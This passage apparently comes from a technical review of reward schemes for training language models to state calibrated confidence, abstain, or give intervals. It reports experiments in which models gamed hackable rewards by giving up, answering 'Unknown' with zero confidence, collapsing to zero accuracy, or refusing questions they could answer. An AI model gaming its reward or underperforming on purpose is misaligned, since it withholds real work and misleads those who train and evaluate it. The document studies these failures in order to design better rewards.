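| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points and greatly improved calibration on the kind of question it trained on. On unfamiliar questions, RLVR made calibration worse than it had been before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error, though an ECE above 0.2 is still large. The benefit also varied by model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy was within a point of RLVR's for both models.

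Some of the gain could have come from the RLCR prompt, which asked the model to analyze its uncertainty, while the RLVR prompt did not. Damani and colleagues tested this by swapping the prompts. Adding the analysis lowered the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it raised the RLCR model's from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

One version of RLCR apparently carried over a habit from mathematics problems, where the answer was always a number. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned this model on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis. On the five unfamiliar datasets its accuracy was 43.8%, seven points below ordinary RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. The reward gives no advantage to failing deliberately, although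 the behavior looked like that kind of hacking. When the researchers added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

RLCR scores one answer at a time, so a model can state 70% for one answer on its first attempt and 60% for a competing answer on its second. On unfamiliar datasets, the confidences for competing answers often added up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error (Brier loss) of the confidences. With three answers, each Brier loss has a weight of one third, below the limit of 1, so the model still gains by making each answer as good as it can. When only one answer can be right, a further reward encourages the model to keep the total confidence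 at or below 100%.

On a medical dataset where several diagnoses may fit, the model that Puri and colleagues trained to list three answers gave 0.77 correct diagnoses per case on average, compared with 0.49 for a model trained with ordinary RLCR and also asked for three. But the first diagnosis from the model trained to give lists was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR with a single answer.

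### When models exploit a hackable reward

Damani and colleagues built a small prediction task to test whether a model would learn to exploit the flaw in the correctness-and-log reward. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. The model trained with the log score soon answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with RLCR kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

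On HotpotQA, the same log reward did not lead to a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and ECE was 0.07. This test might have missed some hacking, because its questions came with all the needed paragraphs, and the incentive to give up would have been strongest when paragraphs were missing. But the model scored 53.6% on the six other datasets, almost the same as RLVR, so it cannot have been giving up widely.

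Tan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it for 500 steps on each of four datasets, using a version of GRPO that omits the division by spread. They prompted the model to aim for the highest score and explained that higher confidence would raise its score if it was right and lower it if it was wrong. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems. The figures are percent accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

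| Reward | Hackable? | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA (hard only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | No | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | Yes | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | Yes | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
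| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | Not at the allowed confidences | 95 / 74 / 31 | 53 / 41 / 43 | 63 / 42 / 21 | 65 |
| f = c, g = c + ln(1 − c) | No | 95 / 75 / 32 | 33 / 23 / 29 | 61 / 40 / 19 | 64 |

The results for HotpotQA with paragraphs removed fit the algebra best. At k = 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected if it gave up where it was least likely to succeed. The log reward, which makes giving up worthwhile over a wider range of beliefs, did more damage at every level. By the end of training, hacked models gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

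Both hackable rewards wiped out accuracy on DeepMath-103K. The drop is larger than the algebra predicts, because a model that could identify the problems it could solve would have kept answering them. The trained models seem to have learned to give up on every problem before they learned to identify the ones they could solve.

Yet the k = 2 reward did no visible harm on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. Neither hackable reward did much harm on ordinary HotpotQA. The damage was severe on the two datasets where the model trained on correctness alone got fewer than half of the questions right, and slight on the two where it got about two thirds right. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking appears. A designer should not take one run without visible harm as evidence that a hackable reward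 is safe, particularly if the next dataset will be harder.

Partial hacking can also look like success. On BigMath as a whole, training on correctness alone gave 67.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.317, while the log reward with weight 1 gave 63.4% and 0.083. A team might accept that trade, but the k = 1 Brier reward did better on both measures, with 66.8% and 0.024. Breaking accuracy down by difficulty or counting the answers given with confidence near 0 makes the loss easier to see.

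The scheme in the last row of the table has a different weakness. It meets all three conditions, so an agent never gains by giving up, yet accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell by roughly a third or more. This is probably because the scheme gives very little reward for effort on hard questions. An honest agent with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.30 from a plain correctness reward, 0.09 from the k = 1 Brier scheme and 0.05 from this one. In a noisy training run, the model might not learn much from such a small advantage over giving up.

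The k = 1 reward has a milder form of the same problem. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under plain RLVR, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A team that cares about hard questions could lower k to 0.5, which increases the gain from 10% to 20% to 0.065 and keeps the reward strictly proper.

### Why strictly proper rewards can still lean

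A strictly proper reward can penalize overstating a belief more than understating it by the same amount, as the log score does for a belief of 0.7. With the same belief, under the scheme with f = c and g = c + ln(1 − c), stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Tan and colleagues call this asymmetry an underconfidence bias. They also construct a family of schemes with the opposite bias. In one of these, with its setting at 4, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.018 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.024.

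If w, the quantity from the slope condition, increases with confidence, overstating confidence lowers the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount. The reverse holds if w decreases. For the Brier score, w is constant, so both lower the expected reward equally.

Despite these biases, an agent still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. Expected reward is linear in p, so an agent that thinks its chance of being right is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8 does best to state 0.7. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that the biases matter when a model is unsure of its own chance of being right. The biases can matter when the reports are noisy. If a model aims at 0.7 but its stated numbers scatter around that value, it earns more reward by aiming slightly toward the side where errors lose less. The biases can also matter if training stops before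 the model has fully corrected its confidence.

The results on BigMath broadly follow the expected order. The table lists the schemes from most lenient towards overconfidence to most lenient towards underconfidence. A negative number means the model was overconfident on average.

| Reward | Accuracy minus average confidence |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | −0.317 |
| Overconfidence bias, setting 1,000 | −0.183 |
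| Overconfidence bias, setting 4 | −0.038 |
| Overconfidence bias, setting 1 | −0.015 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | −0.024 |
| Underconfidence bias, setting 1 | −0.019 |
| Underconfidence bias, setting 4 | +0.042 |
| f = c, g = c + ln(1 − c) | −0.005 |

The differences among the last six rows are small and not all in the predicted order. The large error in the second row may come more from weak incentives than from bias. At a confidence of 0.9, that scheme's w is about 0.19, less than a tenth of the Brier score's 2, so training does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident. For most purposes, the choice among the milder schemes matters much less than whether the reward is strictly proper and safe from hacking.

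### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A team that does not need to improve accuracy can also avoid the problem by training only the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score and gives no extra reward for correct answers, which is the kind of reward that destroyed accuracy in the experiments above. Its model kept its accuracy because the training procedure treats the model's answer as part of the question and rewards or penalizes only the confidence that follows. The event being predicted is therefore fixed, as it is for a weather forecaster, and the log score is strictly proper.

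They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, while ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023. Across four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy changed by less than two points, and ECE fell to between 0.026 and 0.148. The improvement did not always carry over to new subjects. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose from 0.282 to 0.293 on commonsense questions.

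Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence at 0.001 and 0.999, so a wrong answer given with confidence 10 has a log score of −6.9 before they rescale the reward. With these confidence levels, the model should state 10 only if its belief is above about 98%, and 9 if its belief is somewhat lower. Anyone reusing the method would need to clip the confidence itself, as their text describes, because the formula printed for wrong answers limits the wrong end of the range and would still take the logarithm of zero when the model states 10.

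The protection depends on using the reward to train only the stated confidence, not the answer. If a programmer applies the same reward to the whole response, the model can again earn more by answering badly. Even when the reward applies only to the confidence, the same network produces the answer, so training could accidentally change the answer too. The reward doesn't favor changes that raise or lower accuracy, which fits the small movements in accuracy in both directions.

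Damani and colleagues tested a similar split with the Brier score, starting from their RLVR model and updating only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas training on the full response had reduced it to zero. ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and the confidence values were not much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other, and also that a model already trained with RLVR may be a poor starting point. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got far better separation from a model without RLVR training, which gives some support to the second explanation, though they used different questions and a different score.

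## Right-or-wrong grading and rewards for abstaining

When an agent can either answer or say "I don't know", its choice signals only whether its confidence in its answer is above or below some threshold. The reward determines that threshold.

Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose an agent's best answer to an open question has a 10% chance of being right. Its expected score is 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. On 100 such questions, an agent that always guesses scores about 10, because its roughly 90 wrong answers subtract nothing, while an agent that always abstains scores 0. Guessing still has the higher expected score if the agent believes its answer has only a 1% chance of being right, and at 0% the two expected scores are equal.

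### Accuracy scores and confident errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that right-or-wrong grading helps hallucinations persist, meaning the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Some hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of its training text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, can only be memorized. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, even if the training text contains no errors.

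Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But developers compare models and methods by accuracy, which counts abstaining as failure, so a method that replaces errors with "I don't know" tends to look worse. The same team had already proposed in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that benchmark makers change the scoring of the tests that dominate leaderboards, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

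For evidence, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Its ten-point scale may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false facts. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
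|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so the original ranking reflected how readily each model guessed more than its knowledge.

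Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on four frontier models, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the scoring deducted a point for each error. With the penalty stated in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the safeguard and 0.30 with it. The other three models followed the same pattern.

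The experiment supports error penalties more clearly than it supports open rubrics. The safeguard improved the score even when the penalty was unstated. The paper also reports that the safeguard helps under an open rubric with no penalty, but there it picked the better of two answers and never abstained. Stating the penalty did improve the models' own decisions, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.18, but at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

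The wider causal claim is harder to establish, because the experiment shows which methods a score favors, not how much developers follow the score. They don't always follow it, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy was lower. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so tests with unstated scoring are closer to ordinary use. They note too that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess that...".

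### Setting the price of an error

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An agent with belief p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold t, the designer sets

L = t/(1 − t).

The table gives the expected reward for answering. The agent does best to abstain wherever it is negative.

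| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Belief 0.1 | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A reward of t for abstaining and zero for an error leads to the same choices. An auditor can find the threshold of any three-level reward by subtracting the reward for a wrong answer from the reward for abstaining, then dividing by the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

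With a single threshold, an agent's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its belief is above or below that threshold. At t = 0.75, an agent with a belief of 0.76 answers, as does one with a belief of 0.99, while agents with beliefs of 0.05 and 0.74 both abstain. A user who needs 90% reliability cannot tell which answers to keep.

### Averaging over thresholds

The designer can recover the agent's exact belief by drawing the threshold at random after the agent states a confidence c. A program submits the answer only if c is above the threshold. If an agent with a belief of 0.6 states 0.8, its answer is also submitted at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where it expects to lose. If it states 0.5, its answer is withheld at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, where it expects to gain. It has to state 0.6 for its answer to be submitted at every threshold where it expects to gain and at no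 others.

No real draw is needed, because the reward can be the average over all thresholds. If every threshold has equal weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), one of the pairs that Tan and colleagues tested. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first rescale each quiz to give 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This leaves each threshold where it was and keeps the rewards bounded. The average is then

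2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

This is the correctness-and-Brier reward used in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that any other non-negative weighting with a finite average also gives a proper reward under which the agent never gains by making deliberate errors. But if a designer leaves out the thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent has no reason to distinguish between beliefs in that range.

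Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with one threshold at a time. Each prompt stated a random threshold t, and the reward applied the matching penalty for errors. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and its mix of right answers, errors and refusals barely changed with t. They then had the model state a confidence and trained it on the reward averaged over thresholds. A program later compared the stated confidence with the user's threshold.

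They trained on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. In the table, separation is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE is a smoothed version of the usual expected calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
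| Trained on right or wrong only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Trained on the average over equal thresholds | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Trained with more weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Right-or-wrong training, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The critic is the reward-predicting network that GRPO omits. Its prediction of success was the best-calibrated measure of confidence on this test and added no overhead.

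The paper emphasizes that its small model beats GPT-5 on a measure of how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers. The measure compares each model's ratio with and without abstaining, so a model that makes many errors has more room to improve. The small model had also been trained on mathematics with this reward, while GPT-5 was only given a prompt. The separation scores are better evidence that the training taught the model to recognize its own mistakes.

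Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA, which the model had not trained for. Separation rose from 0.561 to 0.704 and ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues note that this calibration is on a par with that of some frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model got only 5.8% of answers right, so an ECE of 0.459 means its average stated confidence was probably around 50%. The critic transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.665.

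### Three-level rewards in training

Many teams train models with a fixed reward for each of the three outcomes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents answered 43.5% of questions wrongly before training and 19.4% after. Its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, though training with a reward that only graded answers as right or wrong raised it to 60.3%.

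In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward can produce far more abstention. They trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and described an "abstention trap". Early in training, many of the groups of responses that GRPO samples contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training repeatedly favors abstaining over answering. In their runs with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

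In their alternative, KARL, the reward for abstaining depends on the group of sampled responses. It is −1, the same as for an error, if any response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. KARL also mixes in right-or-wrong training at first, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The last column below is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the score under the fixed three-level reward.

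| Model and test | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, four benchmarks with retrieval (Wei and colleagues) | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| | Three-level | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |
| Llama, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | Right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| | Three-level | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
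| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | Right or wrong | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| | Three-level | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Whether 83% is too much abstention depends on the penalty for an error. Under its own training reward, the Qwen model that abstained on 83% of questions did better than the KARL version. KARL also encourages answering at much lower confidence. When the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%. A team that wants a threshold of 0.2 can get one more simply by lowering the penalty for an error to 0.25.

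Two other proposals vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the fixed reward for setting the threshold at 0.5 regardless of difficulty. It instead gives abstaining a reward of 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 0.5, so the change strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a base reward for abstaining that falls as the estimated chance of success rises. If that base reward is one minus the current chance of success, the threshold is again 0.5, before a further correction for refusing too much or too little.

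The size of the reward for abstaining matters most when a model's confidence is often close to the threshold for answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this reward on four-option medical exam questions, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite, 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen, 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
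|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At a threshold of 0.25, even a random guess among four options breaks even, so neither model abstained. Granite, which got 47% right before training, went from almost always answering to mostly abstaining as the threshold reached 0.5. The total abstention at 0.65 was more than the expected reward justified. About 70% of the answers Granite still gave at 0.5 were right, so some should have been worth giving at 0.65 too. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

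Training can also produce too little abstention. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model never learned to abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or for expressing uncertainty, and 0 for an error. This puts the threshold at 1, and an agent that always abstained would earn the maximum. Yet the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. According to the paper, the simplest course for the model was to keep the answers it was confident in.

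### How a penalty can silence known answers

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, agree that a rational agent should follow the threshold rule, but show that gradient training can teach a model to do the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first word decided whether it answered or refused. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

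The model learned a general habit of refusing from its losses on hard questions. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. Recovery is slow because the updates to the choice between answering and refusing shrink as refusal approaches certainty. Many training setups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original behavior. In this setup the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor, so it cannot bring the answers back. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed equally fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

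They propose having the model always answer and report a confidence during training, and applying the threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. The reward is Brier-based, with extra weight on correctness. The larger model reached 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05 with this method. However, a separate linear readout of the model's internal state supplied the confidence, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence would work as well.

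The model collapses into always abstaining only if answering every question in the training mixture would earn a negative average reward. Wei and colleagues report no such collapse, possibly because their mixture did not meet this condition. Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet it, and they did not test refusals written in free text. A team can check its own data before training by computing the average reward for answering everything. During training, average reward is a poor warning sign because it rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

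### Graders that accept any match

All of these thresholds assume that an answer names one thing. Suppose an agent has three candidates with beliefs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the grader looks for the right answer anywhere in the response. Naming the best candidate succeeds 40% of the time, and listing all three succeeds 90% of the time. Listing can still be rewarded when errors are penalized. With t = 0.75, the single answer has an expected reward of −1.4, so the agent should abstain rather than give it, but the list has an expected reward of 0.6. If the agent also states its confidence, it can honestly report 90% for the list. That figure is calibrated, but the user learns little from it about which candidate to believe.

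The grader can require a single final answer or penalize each wrong candidate separately. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) per wrong candidate, a candidate is worth listing only if the agent's belief in it exceeds t. At t = 0.25, the agent lists the first two candidates. When t is 0.5 or higher, the agent never gains by listing two mutually exclusive answers.

Lenient judging has a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models used as graders sometimes accept long responses that are wrong, even in mathematics. A judge that passes 30% of wrong answers lowers a nominal threshold of 0.75 to an effective 0.64.

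### A benchmark that subtracts points for errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its Net Score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and models lose nothing for refusing. The implied confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0.5. At the launch of the first version, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

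The current leader is Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 would rank first on accuracy alone, with 68% of questions right, but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini's score and its published hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

The company ranks models by an overall index, which uses a different formula. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, including abstentions, so the belief above which answering raises the index depends on the model's record. A model that gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest would raise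 its index by answering one more question only if its belief in the answer were above two thirds.

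## Interval rewards that pay for hits and narrowness

When the answer is a number, an agent can express its uncertainty by giving a range. Suppose a designer asks a language model for a 90% interval for the length of a bridge, meaning a range to which the model assigns a 90% probability of containing the true length. A grader who knows the true length can check whether the interval contains it (a hit) and measure how wide the interval is. The most obvious rewards use only these two measurements.

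If the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the best interval is unlimited. "Between zero and a million kilometers" is a hit for every bridge. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in their review of methods for making intervals, *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, that a model which always outputs the full range of possible values meets any coverage requirement, but its output means very little. If the reward only penalizes width, the best interval is a single point, which incurs no penalty but almost never equals the true length.

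### One point for a hit, minus a charge for width

The usual compromise gives a reward of 1 for a hit and subtracts λ times the width, where the designer chooses λ. Moving one end of the interval outward by a small distance d raises the chance of a hit by d times the density of the agent's belief at that end, and it increases the width penalty by λd. The agent therefore does best to widen the interval until the density at each end falls to λ, whether or not it believes the resulting interval has a 90% chance of a hit.

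If the belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best interval extends on each side of the center by

σ × √(2 ln(0.399/(λσ))).

When λσ reaches 0.399, the density never exceeds λ, so the best interval is a single point. The table shows the results for λ = 0.1 per meter when the designer has asked for 90% intervals.

| Standard deviation of belief (m) | Width of honest 90% interval | Width of best interval | Coverage of best interval | Expected reward, honest | Expected reward, best |
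|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 76% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 55% | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 39% | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 0 | 0% | −0.42 | 0 |

The agent slightly understates its confidence when it knows the answer well and overstates it most when it knows least. A designer who tuned λ on questions where the standard deviation was about 1 would see 90% coverage and might conclude that the reward worked.

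The width also stops indicating how uncertain the agent is. It peaks at 4.8 meters, when the standard deviation is about 2.4, and shrinks as the standard deviation grows further. An agent with a standard deviation of 1 and an agent with a standard deviation of about 3.6 both do best by stating an interval 3.3 meters wide. A user cannot tell from the width that the first interval contains the truth 90% of the time and the second only 36%.

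Whole-number answers can produce an even sharper switch. Suppose the question asks for a year, and the width is the last year minus the first. An agent that considers eight consecutive years equally likely gains 0.125 in hit probability for each year it adds and loses 0.1 for the extra width, so it states all eight and is always right. An agent that considers 20 years equally likely gains only 0.05 for each extra year, so it does best to name a single year, which is right 5% of the time.

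The effect of the width penalty λ also depends on the units. With λ = 0.1 per meter, an agent whose belief has a standard deviation of half a meter states an interval with 96% coverage. If a programmer switches the answers to centimeters and leaves λ at 0.1, the standard deviation becomes 50 and the interval that maximizes the agent's reward shrinks to a point. Dividing every width by the range of the data removes the dependence on units, but coverage still falls as the agent's uncertainty rises.

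A designer who wants to know the range in which each extra meter adds at least 10 percentage points to the chance of a hit can use this reward to elicit an honest answer. The reward is improper when the designer asks for a 90% interval instead.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians have used this reward, with the sign reversed, to compare methods for constructing confidence intervals. *Decision Approach and Empirical Bayes FCR-Controlling Interval for Mixed Prior Model* (2009) traces it to Faith (1976). Casella, Hwang and Robert showed in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (1993) that it can lead to paradoxical results in the familiar problem of estimating the mean of a normal population whose spread is unknown.

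The standard 95% interval for the mean of five measurements is about 2.5 times as wide as their sample standard deviation, s. At λ = 0.1, the width penalty exceeds the reward for a hit on any interval wider than 10. So whenever s is above about 4.0, a single point scores higher than the standard interval, even if that interval contains the mean. A statistician could report the standard interval when s is small and a point when s is large, and never score worse than by always reporting the interval. The reward therefore ranks a method that stops reporting uncertainty when the data are noisy above the standard one.

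The interval with the best expected reward has the same flaw. Under the standard prior, which assumes very little about the mean and spread, the statistician's belief about the mean after five measurements has a peak density of about 0.84/s. The best interval is therefore a point when s is above 8.4, which is when the data are least informative.

Casella and colleagues proposed replacing the linear penalty for width with a curved one. According to madhadron's summary of their paper in *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, the penalty must level off at exactly 1 as the interval grows. If it levels off above 1, the penalty for a very wide interval exceeds the reward for a hit. If it levels off below 1, an unlimited interval always earns a positive reward, so a sufficiently uncertain agent does best by stating one.

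A curved penalty on width prevents the collapse to a point, but coverage still varies with the agent's uncertainty. For example, a penalty of w/(w + 10) for an interval of width w starts with the same slope as the linear penalty with λ = 0.1 and levels off at 1. For normal beliefs with standard deviations of 1, 3, 10 and 100, the best intervals have coverage of about 96%, 94%, 97% and 99.9%. The most uncertain agent now states a very wide interval, whereas it would have stated a point under the linear penalty.

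Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, proved that a simpler change removes the paradox. Dividing the width by the population's true standard deviation makes the usual confidence interval the best one, for a suitable λ. This fits the algebra above, where coverage depended only on λσ. But the scorer has to know the true standard deviation, which is rarely possible outside a proof or a simulation. If a training reward used the agent's own reported standard deviation, the agent could lower the penalty for wide intervals by exaggerating that figure.

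Kabaila doesn't recommend the modified reward for other problems either. He argues that width and coverage are too different to add together, and that statisticians should minimize expected width subject to a firm minimum on coverage. In his setting, the minimum applies at every possible value of the unknown quantities. A coverage requirement that applies only on average is much weaker, as the batch example below shows.

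### Which intervals a score can elicit

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for many kinds of belief, no formula rewards the narrowest possible 90% interval. They call a type of interval elicitable if some score makes the honest answer strictly better, in expectation, than any answer that does not meet the request.

| What the designer asks for | Elicitable? |
|---|---|
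| The interval that leaves 5% of the belief below it and 5% above it | Yes, with a family of scores that includes the interval score |
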